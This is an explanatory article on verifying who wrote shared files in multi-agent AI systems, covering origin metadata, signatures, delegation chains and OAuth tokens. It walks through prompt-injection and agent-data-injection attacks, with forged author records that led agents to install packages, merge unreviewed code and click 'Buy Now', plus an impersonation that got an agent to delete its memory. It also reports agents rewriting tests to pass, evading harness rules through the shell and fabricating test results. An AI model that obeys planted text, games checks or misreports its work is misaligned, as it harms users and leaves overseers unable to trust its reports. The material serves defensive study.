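# Authentication, authorisation and integrity when AI agents read each other's files

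## How AI agents share files, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can use tools to read and write files, run commands and search the web. Many projects now use several agents on one job, and the agents often pass work to each other through files. For example, one leaves notes, another takes a task from a list, and a third writes a verdict that a fourth acts on. People have shared folders for decades, mostly without much thought for security, because they know their colleagues and can ask when something looks odd. Agents act on what they read, often with nobody watching, so it matters who wrote a file, whether that writer was authorised to, and whether anyone has changed the text since.

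Engineers call the program around the model the *harness*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how coding agents damage the files they work on, describes what the model and the harness each do. The model produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The harness carries out the call, passes the result back to the model and runs the model again. A session can include hundreds of these rounds. The model never accesses the disk directly. Apart from what it learned in training, it can use only the text in its *context window*, which is limited in length and which the harness supplies at each round. This text includes the user's request, standing instructions, earlier calls and their results, and any files the agent has opened.

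Each agent has its own context window. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for running several copies of the company's coding agent as a team, a new team member does not receive the lead's earlier conversation. Other agents can't access what one agent has worked out until it sends or stores that information somewhere. Agents often store it in a *shared store*, which is any directory, file, database or cache that more than one agent can read and at least one can write to.

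### The path of one file

Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a tool that lets a model keep notes between conversations, and gives the exact formats for writing and reading them. To save a note, an agent's model emits a call containing a command (`create`), a path such as `/memories/notes.txt`, and the text. The call has no field for an author. It hardly needs one at this stage, because the harness is running the agent's loop and can identify which agent made the call.

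The harness then writes the text to the path. An ordinary disk stores the text along with the operating system's usual file metadata, including the file's name, size, last modification time and the user account that owns it. Agents generally run with their user's privileges, so three agents on one laptop all write as the same account, and the record of which agent wrote the file is lost between the tool call and the disk.

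Later, another agent's model emits a `view` call with the same path. The harness fetches the file and returns a header with the path, followed by the text with numbered lines, into the reading agent's context window. If the text contains a name, that name is the reader's only evidence of who wrote the file, and it is there because the writer typed it.

A developer can fix this, because Anthropic leaves storage to the developer and lets the application return text that differs from the recommended format. The harness could log which agent made each `create` call and print that agent's name at the top of every `view` of the file. It has to do both, because although a complete log helps an investigator afterwards, the reading model cannot use a record that never enters its context window.

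### What agents keep in shared files

Working notes are the most open-ended kind of shared file. *RepLLM* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a paper on computer networking into running code using four agents: one parses the paper, one designs the software, one writes it, and one audits and repairs it. They work through a directory called `shared_memory`, which is open to all four. Its central file, `arch.json`, starts as the design agent's plan. Later stages update it in place, adding data formats, an outline of each step's logic and the script that starts the program, so the file has no single author. Agents don't have to request the file. When a stage needs it, the software reads the latest version from disk, wraps it in a block tagged with the language (JSON, Python) and adds it to the prompt, without identifying who wrote it. Always using the latest version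 guards against stale data, but it also lets a bad edit reach the next stage at once. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, is stricter and lets each subagent write only inside its own directory.

Task lists hold less text but affect what agents do more directly. A Claude Code team keeps its list in a directory under `~/.claude/tasks/`. Each task is marked pending, in progress or completed, and no agent can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are completed. When one agent marks a task completed, another can therefore start work that depends on it. The harness locks files while an agent claims a task, so two agents can't claim the same one. The lock controls the order of writes but doesn't verify that a task marked "completed" is actually finished.

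Memory files carry text from one session to later ones. When the memory tool is on, the model is instructed to check its `/memories` directory before doing anything else, so a sentence stored there can affect every later session.

The harness loads instruction and configuration files without an agent requesting them. Every member of a Claude Code team starts with the project's `CLAUDE.md` in its context window, where the text counts as instructions from the start.

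Each member of a Claude Code team has a mailbox, which is also a file, in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data). The harness checks that each entry has the right format before delivering it. Anthropic also has the harness label each message for the receiving model as coming from another Claude session and not from the user. The harness adds this label, not the sender, which is unusual among the shared files described here.

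### One file and three questions

Suppose three agents share one directory. A researcher gathers material from the web, a coder writes software, and a reviewer checks it. All three can write to every file. The coder has instructions to release the software to customers once a file named `review.md` contains the line "author: reviewer, status: approved". The release is a *sensitive action*, a tool call with serious effects.

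The author part of that line is *origin metadata*, information attached to a file about who or what produced it and when. It is also *self-reported*, meaning the writer fills it in and nothing else checks it, so any of the three agents can forge it. *Beyond Memory* (2026) proposes a shared wiki for people and coding agents with similar attributions, such as "by: A. Smith via claude-code". Naming both the person and the agent distinguishes two people using the same agent, or two agents used by the same person.

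In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied the records of a London startup where he is technical lead. The firm required someone other than a change's author to approve it before it entered the main version of its software. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, 263 changes met this requirement, excluding those made by an automatic updating program. For 71 of them, the only approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's own account on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by Manji. He had made some of the decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which. This is one small firm, described by the person whose account was used, but the same problem could arise wherever records show only which account approved a change, and not who made the decision.

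Whether the coder can trust `review.md` depends on who wrote it, whether the writer was allowed to, and whether the file has changed since. *Authentication* means establishing which principal produced a file or request, where a *principal* is any person, agent or program to which one can attribute actions and give permissions. *Authorisation* means deciding whether a principal may perform an action, in this case writing an approval. *Integrity* means that nobody without the right to do so has changed the data. Any one of the three can fail while the other two hold. In each of the following cases, the coder finds the line it expects and releases the software.

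Authentication can fail even when authorisation and integrity hold. Suppose the project's owner lets either the reviewer or the researcher approve releases. The researcher checks the code and writes an approval, using an old review as a template and leaving "reviewer" in the author line. The researcher had the right to approve, and nobody changed the file afterwards, but the coder credits the approval to the reviewer. If the release is faulty, the owner will look for the error in a check that the reviewer never made. Even if the reviewer had written the approval, the coder would have had no way to verify the author line.

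For authorisation, suppose the owner withdraws the reviewer's right to approve releases because it has been passing bad code, but nobody changes the permissions on the directory, and the reviewer writes another approval. The reviewer had no right to give that approval, even though the author line is accurate, the file is unaltered, and the coder might have proof of both.

Integrity can fail without any agent doing wrong. Suppose the reviewer writes the usual approval line and adds below it that the approval covers only the test server. A program then copies the directory to another machine, but the copy stops early and the last line is lost. The reviewer wrote the remaining text and was authorised to write it, but an agent reading the copied `review.md` would see an approval that is no longer limited to the test server.

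### Where the trouble comes from

The threat model lists what a defence must handle: outside text that steers one of the agents, an agent that misbehaves without outside help, and an honest mistake. It assumes that the harness and the operating system work as designed, so it excludes an intruder who controls the machine itself.

In *prompt injection*, text in the material an agent reads makes it act against its user's wishes. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV, which the recruiter's screening model then follows as if the recruiter had written it. Databases once had a similar weakness, but programmers can now prevent it by passing commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language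 model can't enforce this separation because instructions, files and web pages all reach it as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and it predicts what comes next. Training a model to prioritise its real instructions makes an attack less likely to work, as does marking outside text as data, but David C doubts that anything will rule attacks out altogether.

The evidence since then mostly supports him, though models have become much harder to fool. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that pre-written attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks reused from a public competition among human testers succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. An automated attacker that adapts to its target still succeeded against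 even the most robust models that Kurakin and colleagues tested. They ran the Gemini models without the protections Google can add outside the model, and they counted any planted tool call unrelated to the user's request as a success, whether or not it was harmful. So the results show that models still follow planted instructions, but not how much damage an attacker could do to a finished product.

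An attacker can influence files in a shared directory without having access to them. If the researcher opens a web page containing planted text, that text can steer it into writing an approval into `review.md`. The coder then reads the approval in a tidy file from its own project, without seeing the web page. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested attacks planted in agents' instruction and preference files. In one case, GPT-5.2 did not recognise the planted text as malicious and did not carry it out, but moved it to a different file. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a planted rule about favouring a brand and refused to follow it, but left the deletion to the user, so the rule was still there for later sessions. Both models now have newer successors, but the cases show that an agent can decline to follow planted text without removing it from the files.

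An agent can also misbehave with no outsider involved. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 76 of them, the model pursued a different goal from the one it was given, for instance by changing a test so that it passed instead of fixing the fault it had caught. In 77, the agent could get around the harness's rules through the shell, which runs arbitrary commands. For example, it could use a shell command to read a file that the harness had refused to open through the normal tool. In 11% of the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the harm, it lied about what had happened, in one case by making up test results. The coder might misuse `review.md` in a similar way, because its task is to release the software and it is able to write the missing approval itself.

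Mistakes are probably the most common problem. Among the causes that Zhong and colleagues counted, wrong actions appear in 130 reports, instructions that the model ignored or lost from its context in 56, and prompt injection in 21, with some reports counted under several causes. Public reports are a poor guide to true rates, because people report what they notice and a skilful password theft goes unnoticed, but the gap between mistakes and prompt injection is wide.

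In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared a random sample of 435 reports, in which coding agents described their own work to real users, with logs of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. One agent reported that it had repaired a database's start-up routine, so that the missing tables would now exist. It had changed the code, but the routine discarded every command it was supposed to run because each began with a comment, and the user got the same errors as before. Yang and colleagues call such reports unfaithful and do not claim that the agents meant to deceive.

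If a reviewer believes a report like that without checking it, they may approve the release even though the database still has no tables. Their `review.md` would pass checks of authentication, authorisation and integrity, because the reviewer wrote it, was allowed to write it, and nobody has changed it.

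## Authentication: why a name in a file does not show who wrote it

The author line in `review.md` would be the same whichever agent had typed it. To authenticate the file, the coder needs evidence that would be different if another agent had written it.

### Claims of origin and evidence of origin

The author line in a file is a *claim of origin*, a statement about who produced the file. *Evidence of origin* is a fact that depends on who produced it, such as an entry in a harness's log of `create` calls. The log is evidence because nothing an agent types affects whose name it records.

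Moving the name out of the text helps only if the writer doesn't control the place it moves to. Suppose the three agents keep a second file, `authors.json`, that lists who wrote each document. The researcher can edit that file as easily as it can edit `review.md`. An entry in the harness's log is safer, provided the agents can't write to the log. A digital signature is evidence even inside the file it signs, because only the holder of a private key can compute it.

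The table lists six places where a reader might look for an author's name.

| Field | Who sets it | Who can forge it |
|---|---|---|
| Header line, such as "author: reviewer" | The agent that writes the file | Any agent that can write to the file |
| "from" field in a JSON message | The sending agent, or the harness if it fills in the field itself | Any sending agent, unless the harness fills in the field |
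| File name, such as `reviewer-notes.md` | The agent that creates or renames the file | Any agent that can create or rename files in the directory |
| Git author name | A setting on the machine, or the command that records the change | Anyone who can record a change |
| File's owner | The operating system, from the account that the creating program runs under | Any program running under the same account, and an administrator |
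| Signature | A program that holds the private key | Anyone who obtains the key or gets its holder to sign |

Git, the program that many software projects use to record changes, stores an author name with every change. It takes the name from a setting that the user types in and doesn't check it, though the name looks official in the project's history. So any agent that can record a change can record it under a reviewer's name.

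The owner of a file is harder to forge because the operating system sets it. But it can't distinguish between agents that share an account, and it identifies the account that created the file, which may not be the one that wrote the current text. Another account with permission to edit the file in place can replace all the text without changing the owner.

A "from" field is a claim about who sent the message if the sending agent composes the whole message, but it is evidence if the harness overwrites whatever the sender put there. The message looks the same in both cases, so a developer can tell which it is only by looking at the program that delivers the messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's report on an incident at OpenAI that July, describes agents that chose their own names in a shared store.

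### A forged name and a stolen credential

Evidence of origin helps only a reader that checks it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a handful of agents their own email accounts, file storage and command lines, and connected them to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers probed the agents for two weeks. Discord users can change their display names, but each account keeps a fixed user ID.

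One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Someone else had been asking Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash had begun to refuse. This person changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID wasn't the owner's and refused again. The impostor then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation or its recorded suspicions there, and it accepted the impostor as its owner because of the display name and the tone of the messages. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files containing its memory, tool settings and character description. It also took a new name and accepted a change in who had administrative access.

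The impostor's user ID was the same in both channels. An agent can use IDs to tell whether two messages came from the same account, but to conclude that a message came from the owner, it also has to know the owner's ID. In the shared channel, Ash could compare the new "Chris" with earlier messages, but in the private one it apparently had nothing to compare with. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions, and note that this works only on one platform. In their own set-up, each agent could edit its instruction files, so an impostor who had already fooled the agent in some other way could have it replace the owner's ID with the impostor's own.

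After the two weeks, another researcher used the same trick to impersonate Chris, told Ash about an invented emergency and made accusations against a named person. Ash emailed the accusations to its whole contact list, and within minutes several participants were asking about the message. These are single episodes with one agent, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026, gave each agent an API key, a long random string that a program sends with its requests to prove which account it belongs to. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, describes how anyone could read about 1.5 million agents' keys from the site's database. The site's public code contained a key to the database, which is normal with the database service it used, as long as the developer also restricts which rows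 each visitor can read. Moltbook's developer had not set those restrictions. With any of the agents' API keys, an outsider could have posted and sent messages as that agent. Wiz alerted the site on 31 January 2026, and the site closed the last of the gaps a little over three hours later.

The impostor on Discord used a forged name. Moltbook exposed credentials that anyone could have stolen, although Wiz does not report that attackers took any. The two problems need different remedies. A reader can catch a forged name by checking something the writer can't choose, as Ash did when it looked at the user ID. Checking doesn't help against a stolen key, because the key is genuine. Moltbook would have accepted it and published the thief's posts under the owner's name until the owner noticed the theft, cancelled the key and issued a new one.

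Agents can also give keys away. Wiz found private messages in Moltbook's database in which agents had sent each other keys to outside services, including OpenAI's, in plain text. Similarly, if the reviewer pastes its signing key into a note in a shared directory as a reminder, every agent that reads the note can sign as the reviewer.

Even a key that nobody had stolen showed only which account had made a post, not whether a language model had any part in it. The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, and a person could post as an "agent" by sending a simple web request.

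### When the model misreads a true record

Suppose a system avoids all of these mistakes. It records each sender in a place that no writer controls, the reader checks the record, and no key has leaked. The record still reaches the reading model as text, next to the sender's message.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this. When an agent fetches the comments on a software problem from GitHub, the tool returns a list in which each comment has an author, a role and a body. GitHub supplies the author and role, and the commenter writes the body. Quotation marks, brackets and line breaks separate the parts. An ordinary program reads this punctuation by strict rules, so nothing in the body can pass for a new author field. A language model doesn't apply such rules, so if the body contains text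 that resembles another complete comment, with its own author and role, the model may treat it as one.

The imitation doesn't have to be exact. Programs that handle data usually alter punctuation in the body so that other programs read it as plain text, and databases have long relied on this to stop similar attacks. Choi and colleagues found that models often treated the altered characters as real structure anyway, and that unrelated characters such as dollar signs worked nearly as well.

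Their formal comparison with ordinary prompt injection is short. Let *I* be the instructions from the user and developer, *T* the data that a trusted service supplies, *U* the data that strangers can write, and *A* the attacker's text, which always arrives as part of *U*. An injected instruction succeeds when the model *M* behaves as though the attacker's text were an instruction:

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

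*Agent data injection* succeeds when the model behaves as though the attacker's text had come from the trusted service:

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

An injected instruction diverts the agent from the user's task, whereas injected data misleads the agent while it carries out that task. For example, a developer might ask an agent for the fix that the project's maintainer recommended. The agent finds a comment that seems to be by the maintainer but was written by a stranger, and it installs the software that the comment names.

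Choi and colleagues carried out this attack on three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They also forged a record of each agent's own work. They put it in the description of a proposed code change, which the proposer writes, and made it look like the record that an agent's harness leaves after the agent has inspected the code. The model treated the code as already inspected and found harmless, and merged it without ever looking at it. On web pages, a planted product review made Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser click "Buy Now" while they were looking for more reviews. The review described a "Read More" button and gave it the number that the agent's software had already assigned to the "Buy Now" button.

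Their test on the chat service Slack is the closest to a case where agents share a mailbox. An ordinary member posted a message that included text made to look like a separate message from the channel's administrator. When a user asked Claude Code to summarise the channel, it attributed the member's words to the administrator.

A shared store is open to the same attack. Even if the harness prints the true writer's name at the top of every file, the researcher could write a file that contains a copy of that heading with the reviewer's name in it and an approval underneath. Choi and colleagues did not test files that agents write for each other. But the attack would probably be easier for an agent than for their outsiders, because the attacker needs to know the exact format, and an agent sees it whenever it opens a file.

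### Success rates and defences

Choi and colleagues first tested six models on their own, with questions such as who wrote the first comment in a list. In 112 JSON cases, the models returned the attacker's answer 31.3% to 43.3% of the time. In 45 cases with descriptions of web pages, the rate ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Imitating a whole record worked far better than adding stray fields, which succeeded in 11.8% to 20.0% of the JSON cases.

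Choi and colleagues then built an agent on GPT-5.2 and tested it on simulated office tasks involving email, chat, banking and travel bookings. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts with injected instructions and 49.1% of 108 attempts with injected data. These rates are for bare models and a test agent; for the commercial products, they showed that the attacks can work but didn't measure how often. All six models date from the second half of 2025 and have newer versions, which may be harder to mislead.

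Of the seven defences they added to the test agent, three left the success rate above 40%, and only one stopped every attack.

| Defence | What it does | Injected-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | The model relies on its own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Uses a second model to compare each action with the user's request | 45.4% |
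| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before the agent reads outside text | 40.7% |
| Random tags | Add unpredictable characters to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, without data tracking | Separates the model that reads outside text from the one that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| Progent | Limits the tools and arguments that the agent may use | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, with strict data tracking | Also follows each piece of data back to its source | 0% |

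Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 injected instructions and none of the 108 data attacks. It detects text that gives instructions, and a false author name contains none. AlignmentCheck detects actions that don't fit the user's request, but installing the maintainer's fix does fit when the user has asked for it. It let 94 of the 108 attacks through and referred the other 14 to a human. It identified the planted data as the problem in only one of those 14, so the other 13 warnings would have led a person to look in the wrong place.

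Approval prompts failed for a related reason. Claude in Chrome asked the user before it clicked, but the prompt didn't identify the button or explain the click. The coding agents showed the command they wanted to run and a description written by the misled model. In one case, Claude Code wrote that it was installing a package "as suggested by maintainer". A careful user who trusts the maintainer would approve that. For the unreviewed code, the prompt showed the number of the proposed change but not its contents. The developer could have read the change on GitHub, but they had given that task to the agent.

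Random tags add the least overhead of the defences that helped. The harness adds a few random characters to each field name and instructs the model to trust only fields that carry them. The attacker wrote the planted text before the harness chose the characters, so the text could include them only by luck. OpenAI's Atlas browser already used random identifiers for the buttons on a page, and the purchase attack failed against it. In the tests of models on their own, tags cut the attack success rate on JSON to between 0% and 3%. Attacks succeeded more often against the agent, mainly because of tasks that use a whole list. When a user asked for the total of all transactions, the agent included an invented transaction even though its tag was wrong.

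For files that agents write for each other, the harness would have to choose new tags each time an agent reads one. If it kept the same tags all day, the researcher would see them in one file and could copy them into the next.

Deleting suspicious punctuation from the untrusted text stopped nearly all the attacks on JSON, but links and file paths use the same characters, and the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell from over 80% to about 70%. CaMeL's strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its normal tasks, compared with 86.5% with no added defence. Few companies would accept that drop for general office work, though it might be acceptable for an agent that does one narrow job.

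Choi and colleagues reported the attacks to the companies before publishing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, and Nanobrowser had not replied. According to The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026), Choi said the three large companies had confirmed that the attack was valid, but nobody had told his team of a released or planned fix. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

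### Judging origin from content and style

A capable model may be able to spot some forged messages from their content, without relying on labels. People recognise a colleague's writing and notice a request the colleague would never make. A language model has read far more text than any person, and it could quickly compare a new approval with twenty earlier ones. If the new approval contained praise for code that doesn't exist, or came in an unfamiliar format, the coder would have good reason to stop and ask.

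A forger can avoid all of these signs. It chooses the content and style of what it writes, and in a shared directory it can also read the twenty earlier approvals. Better models don't obviously help, because as the coder gets better at spotting imitations, the researcher gets better at producing them. The agents are often copies of one model with slightly different instructions, in which case there may be hardly any personal style to recognise. An honest reviewer may also write an odd-looking approval because the code was odd.

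Ash refused the impostor in one channel, then accepted the same person in another, partly because of how they wrote. The false comments in the data injection attacks also had plausible content, since attackers can read how a project's maintainers write. Neither study measured how well models can tell one agent's writing from another's, so they may do it well in some settings. But even a good record against careless forgers would be weak evidence that a model could catch a forger who tries to match the style.

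Style is therefore more useful for raising doubts about who wrote a file than for settling them. An approval that doesn't sound like the reviewer is worth checking, but any agent that has read the reviewer's files might have written one that does.

A file's content can prove who wrote it if it includes something that only the true writer could know, such as a password that the owner gave to the reviewer alone. The secret alone provides the proof, whatever the style of the rest of the text. But a password in a shared file works only once, because everyone who reads the file learns it.

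### Whether models act on origin labels

If style doesn't show who wrote a text, the model has to rely on the label. The data injection attacks show that forged labels mislead it. A true label can also fail if the model reads it correctly but gives it too little weight. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* by changing only the label.

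In each of 450 tasks, an agent had to choose its next action, such as which tool to call and which values to give it. The materials for each task included enough reliable evidence to determine the right answer, plus one added statement that supported either that answer or a different one. A marker labelled the statement as coming from a trusted, current source in one version and from an untrusted, external source in the other. The statement's wording and position stayed the same, so any difference in the model's behaviour came from the marker.

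As one measure of how strongly each model favoured the right answer, Liao and colleagues added up log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) for every token in that answer, where *q* is the probability the model gave the token. A misleading statement lowered this score by 2.08 on average when it was marked "trusted" and by 1.10 when it was marked "untrusted", so the statement still had about half of its effect when the models were told not to trust it.

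The effect on what the models did was smaller. Across five models, switching the label on a misleading statement changed the chosen tool or value in 5.4% of cases. The models got 6.7% of the answers wrong with no added statement, 9.5% with a misleading statement marked untrusted, and 12.2% with the same statement marked trusted. The comparison between 6.7% and 9.5% is more informative, because it is less clear that a model should ignore a contradiction from a trusted source. The label's effect also varied widely between models. For Llama-3.3-70B, the untrusted label cut the error rate from 14.7% to 7.4%, but for Qwen3-30B the error rate was 6.3% under one label and 6.0% under the other.

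In a separate test, Liao and colleagues kept the labels but removed some of the good evidence. In one task, the user had authorised two bags for a flight, but an old note of the user's preferences listed four. With all the evidence, Qwen3-4B booked two. When the researchers removed the user's authorisation, it booked four, and when they also removed the old note, it booked two again. In 2.4% of such comparisons, the model was right with all the evidence, wrong when it lost a piece of good evidence, and right again once the unauthorised material was also removed. An agent can therefore have an untrusted note in its context for a long time with no visible effect, then act on it when a better source is missing.

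In the test with switched labels, the models also had a written rule about which sources could settle a question. Without the rule, switching the label on a misleading statement still changed the chosen tool or value in 5.1% of cases, about as often as with the rule. But the overall error rate was similar under both labels, at 15.9% with the trusted label and 14.9% with the untrusted one. The rule lowered these rates to 12.2% and 9.5%. Most of the benefit came from Mistral-Small, whose error rate on statements labelled untrusted fell from 20.8% to 2.7%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite did no better with the rule than without it.

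These are fairly small open-weight models, well behind the best commercial systems of 2026, which may follow labels more reliably. Liao and colleagues also designed the tasks to contain conflicting material, so the error rates don't predict how often an agent would go wrong in ordinary use. But the test was easier for the models than a shared store would be, since every label was true and nobody tried to imitate one.

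A developer can avoid relying on the model's judgement here by having the harness check its own log before the release in the running example. The harness looks up which agent last wrote `review.md` and refuses the coder's call unless it was the reviewer. This check is ordinary software and doesn't read the file's text, so an imitation heading has no effect on it. It works only if "the reviewer" in the log refers to one particular agent.

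## Identity: what counts as one agent

A log entry that credits a file to "the reviewer" could mean a language model, one session of that model, a job that different sessions do on different days, a signing key, or the person the agent works for. These usually go together, so developers rarely have to choose between them. But when an agent restarts, starts a helper or hands its job to another agent, some of these change while others stay the same, and a rule such as "only the reviewer may approve" no longer makes clear who may approve.

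### Five candidates

The *model* is easy to name but does little to tell agents apart, because the researcher, the coder and the reviewer may all be copies of the same one. A change of model still matters to anyone who relies on the reviewer, since a weaker replacement might pass code that the old model would have rejected. *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), an individual's proposal to the IETF, which sets internet standards, ties a user's permission to a cryptographic measurement of the model. If the operator later swaps in a different model, the measurement changes and the software blocks the agent. Making the model a condition of the agent's permission is probably more useful than treating it as a name. But a developer who rents a model over the internet usually can't measure it, and has to trust the provider's word on which version it ran.

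A *run* is one session of an agent, from start to finish. It is the best unit for an investigation. If the reviewer read a malicious page at 10:15, the investigator needs to find everything it wrote later in that run. Runs are less useful for setting rules, because tomorrow's runs don't exist when the owner writes the rule.

Rules therefore tend to name a *role*, such as "reviewer". But a role can't write a file, so a run has to fill the role, and several runs can do so at once.

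A *credential* is a password, key or account that software can check. Checking it doesn't show who is using it, as with Moltbook's exposed keys.

The *user* is the person responsible for what the agent does. Suppose Alice owns the project in the running example. Her name on an approval doesn't show whether she gave it herself or, if not, which of her agents did. The approvals in Manji's account had the same problem.

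A record needs several identifying details. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends recording the agent instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, and what it may do and for how long. For `review.md`, an entry with "run 41, reviewer, Alice" would already answer most questions that come up in practice.

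### Hard cases

Suppose Alice requires two approvals, so the harness starts two runs of one model with the same prompt. If the log records only roles, a single run could approve twice and meet the requirement. Recording which run gave each approval prevents that, but both runs may well miss the same fault because they have the same training and instructions. If Alice wants an independent check, she needs a different model or a person.

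An agent that restarts from its notes begins with an empty context window. It may read "I checked the login code yesterday" and act as if it had, but its only evidence is a file that other agents may have edited. The harness should log the restart as a new run in the same role and credit yesterday's approvals to yesterday's run. Otherwise, someone who edits the notes overnight can attribute false claims to a reviewer with valid credentials.

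The reviewer might also start a subagent to read some test results. If the subagent uses the reviewer's credential, the log can't distinguish the two, and the subagent could approve the release even though its task was only to read. Surapani and colleagues argue that an agent asked to summarise something shouldn't inherit permission to write. They also describe how the user's name is lost when the main agent passes on part of the task and the subagent calls a tool with a credential that identifies only the software. A subagent therefore needs its own run number, narrower permissions and a record of which run started it.

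If Alice gives the reviewer's job to a different model, her rule about reviewers still works, which is the main advantage of naming roles. But if she made the change because the old reviewer was approving bad code, she will want to recheck its approvals, so she needs to know which runs held the role and when. She also has to cancel the old reviewer's credential, or the project will have two reviewers.

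Agents that share their user's operating-system account look the same in the file records, and they can read each other's keys and change each other's settings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned about this in August 2026. According to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese trade-press report from @IT, NIST was concerned that such an agent can easily pass for its user and that an organisation can't easily track individual agents in a central register. NIST suggested running local agents in strict sandboxes, which limit what each one can reach.

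### How one principal speaks for another

Computer scientists worked out how to connect these identities long before language models existed. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) considers a user who logs in to one machine and runs a program that asks a second machine for a file. The second machine receives only a network message and has to determine whose request it is.

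Their central idea is a relation between principals. A *speaks for* B, written A ⇒ B, if a statement by A entitles a reader to proceed as though B had made it too:

If A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s.

"Says" is a technical term here. It covers requests as well as statements, and it applies to keys, network connections and programs as well as people. The links form chains, so if A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C, then A ⇒ C. Another rule, called *handoff*, governs who can create a link:

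If A′ ⇒ A and A′ says (B ⇒ A), then B ⇒ A.

A, or anyone who already speaks for A, can let B speak for A. If anyone else claims that B speaks for A, the claim has no effect.

These rules give a precise meaning to "this run speaks for the reviewer role, which speaks for Alice":

1. The harness receives a request to approve release 7 over a connection that it opened for run 41, so the connection speaks for run 41.
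2. Alice has put the harness in charge of the reviewer role, so the harness speaks for that role. The harness has assigned the role to run 41, so by the handoff rule, run 41 speaks for the reviewer.
3. Alice has stated that the reviewer speaks for her, so by the same rule, it does.
4. The connection therefore speaks for Alice, and the harness can treat the request as hers.

The author line in `review.md` fails at step 2. When the researcher types "author: reviewer", it in effect claims to speak for the reviewer, but it has no authority over that role, so the handoff rule doesn't apply. Alice also has to trust the harness not to approve things in her name, because it speaks for the reviewer and the reviewer speaks for her. Lampson and colleagues make the same point about certification authorities, the organisations that confirm which key belongs to whom. An authority trusted to identify a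 principal can also impersonate that principal.

Step 3 gives the reviewer too much authority, because everything the reviewer says counts as Alice's word, including a request to delete the project. Lampson and colleagues solve this by letting a principal act in a limited role. "Alice as release approver" is a principal with less authority than Alice. Alice can state that the reviewer speaks for "Alice as release approver" and allow that principal only to approve releases.

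Each link also has a lifetime, and a chain lasts only as long as its shortest-lived link. For delegations, Lampson and colleagues suggest about 30 minutes, after which the holder has to ask for a renewal. If the release check had required a current link, the reviewer's new approvals would have stopped counting within about half an hour of the owner withdrawing the right to approve, even though the owner forgot to change the directory's permissions.

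The theory fits language models less well than ordinary programs. Lampson and colleagues treat playing a role much like running a program that meets a specification. A machine can confirm which program it is running by computing a *digest*, a short value that depends on all of the program's code. A harness could do the same for an agent's model and instructions, but the agent's behaviour also depends on what it reads. A planted web page can make run 41 act against Alice's interests without changing the digest or breaking any link in the chain. Alice therefore takes a risk when she lets a run speak for the reviewer, because it may not behave like one.

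### Delegation and impersonation

If a service records only the chain's conclusion, that the request comes from Alice, it has no record of the run. Lampson and colleagues avoid this with another kind of principal, "B for A", meaning B acting on A's behalf. A and B must both agree to the arrangement, and both names stay in the record.

Online services draw a similar distinction when they use OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to their accounts without handing over a password. The program presents a *token*, which is data from an authorisation server that sets out whose access it has and what it may do. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard also known as RFC 8693, define how a program can trade one token for another. The new token can work by *impersonation* or *delegation*. If run 41 impersonates Alice, the token names only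 her:

`{"sub": "alice"}`

With delegation, it names both:

`{"sub": "alice", "act": {"sub": "reviewer-run-41"}}`

The `sub` field identifies the subject, whose rights the token carries, and `act` identifies the actor using those rights. A service that receives the impersonation token can't distinguish run 41 from Alice. Impersonation may be the only option with an old service that has accounts only for people, but the service's records won't show that an agent acted.

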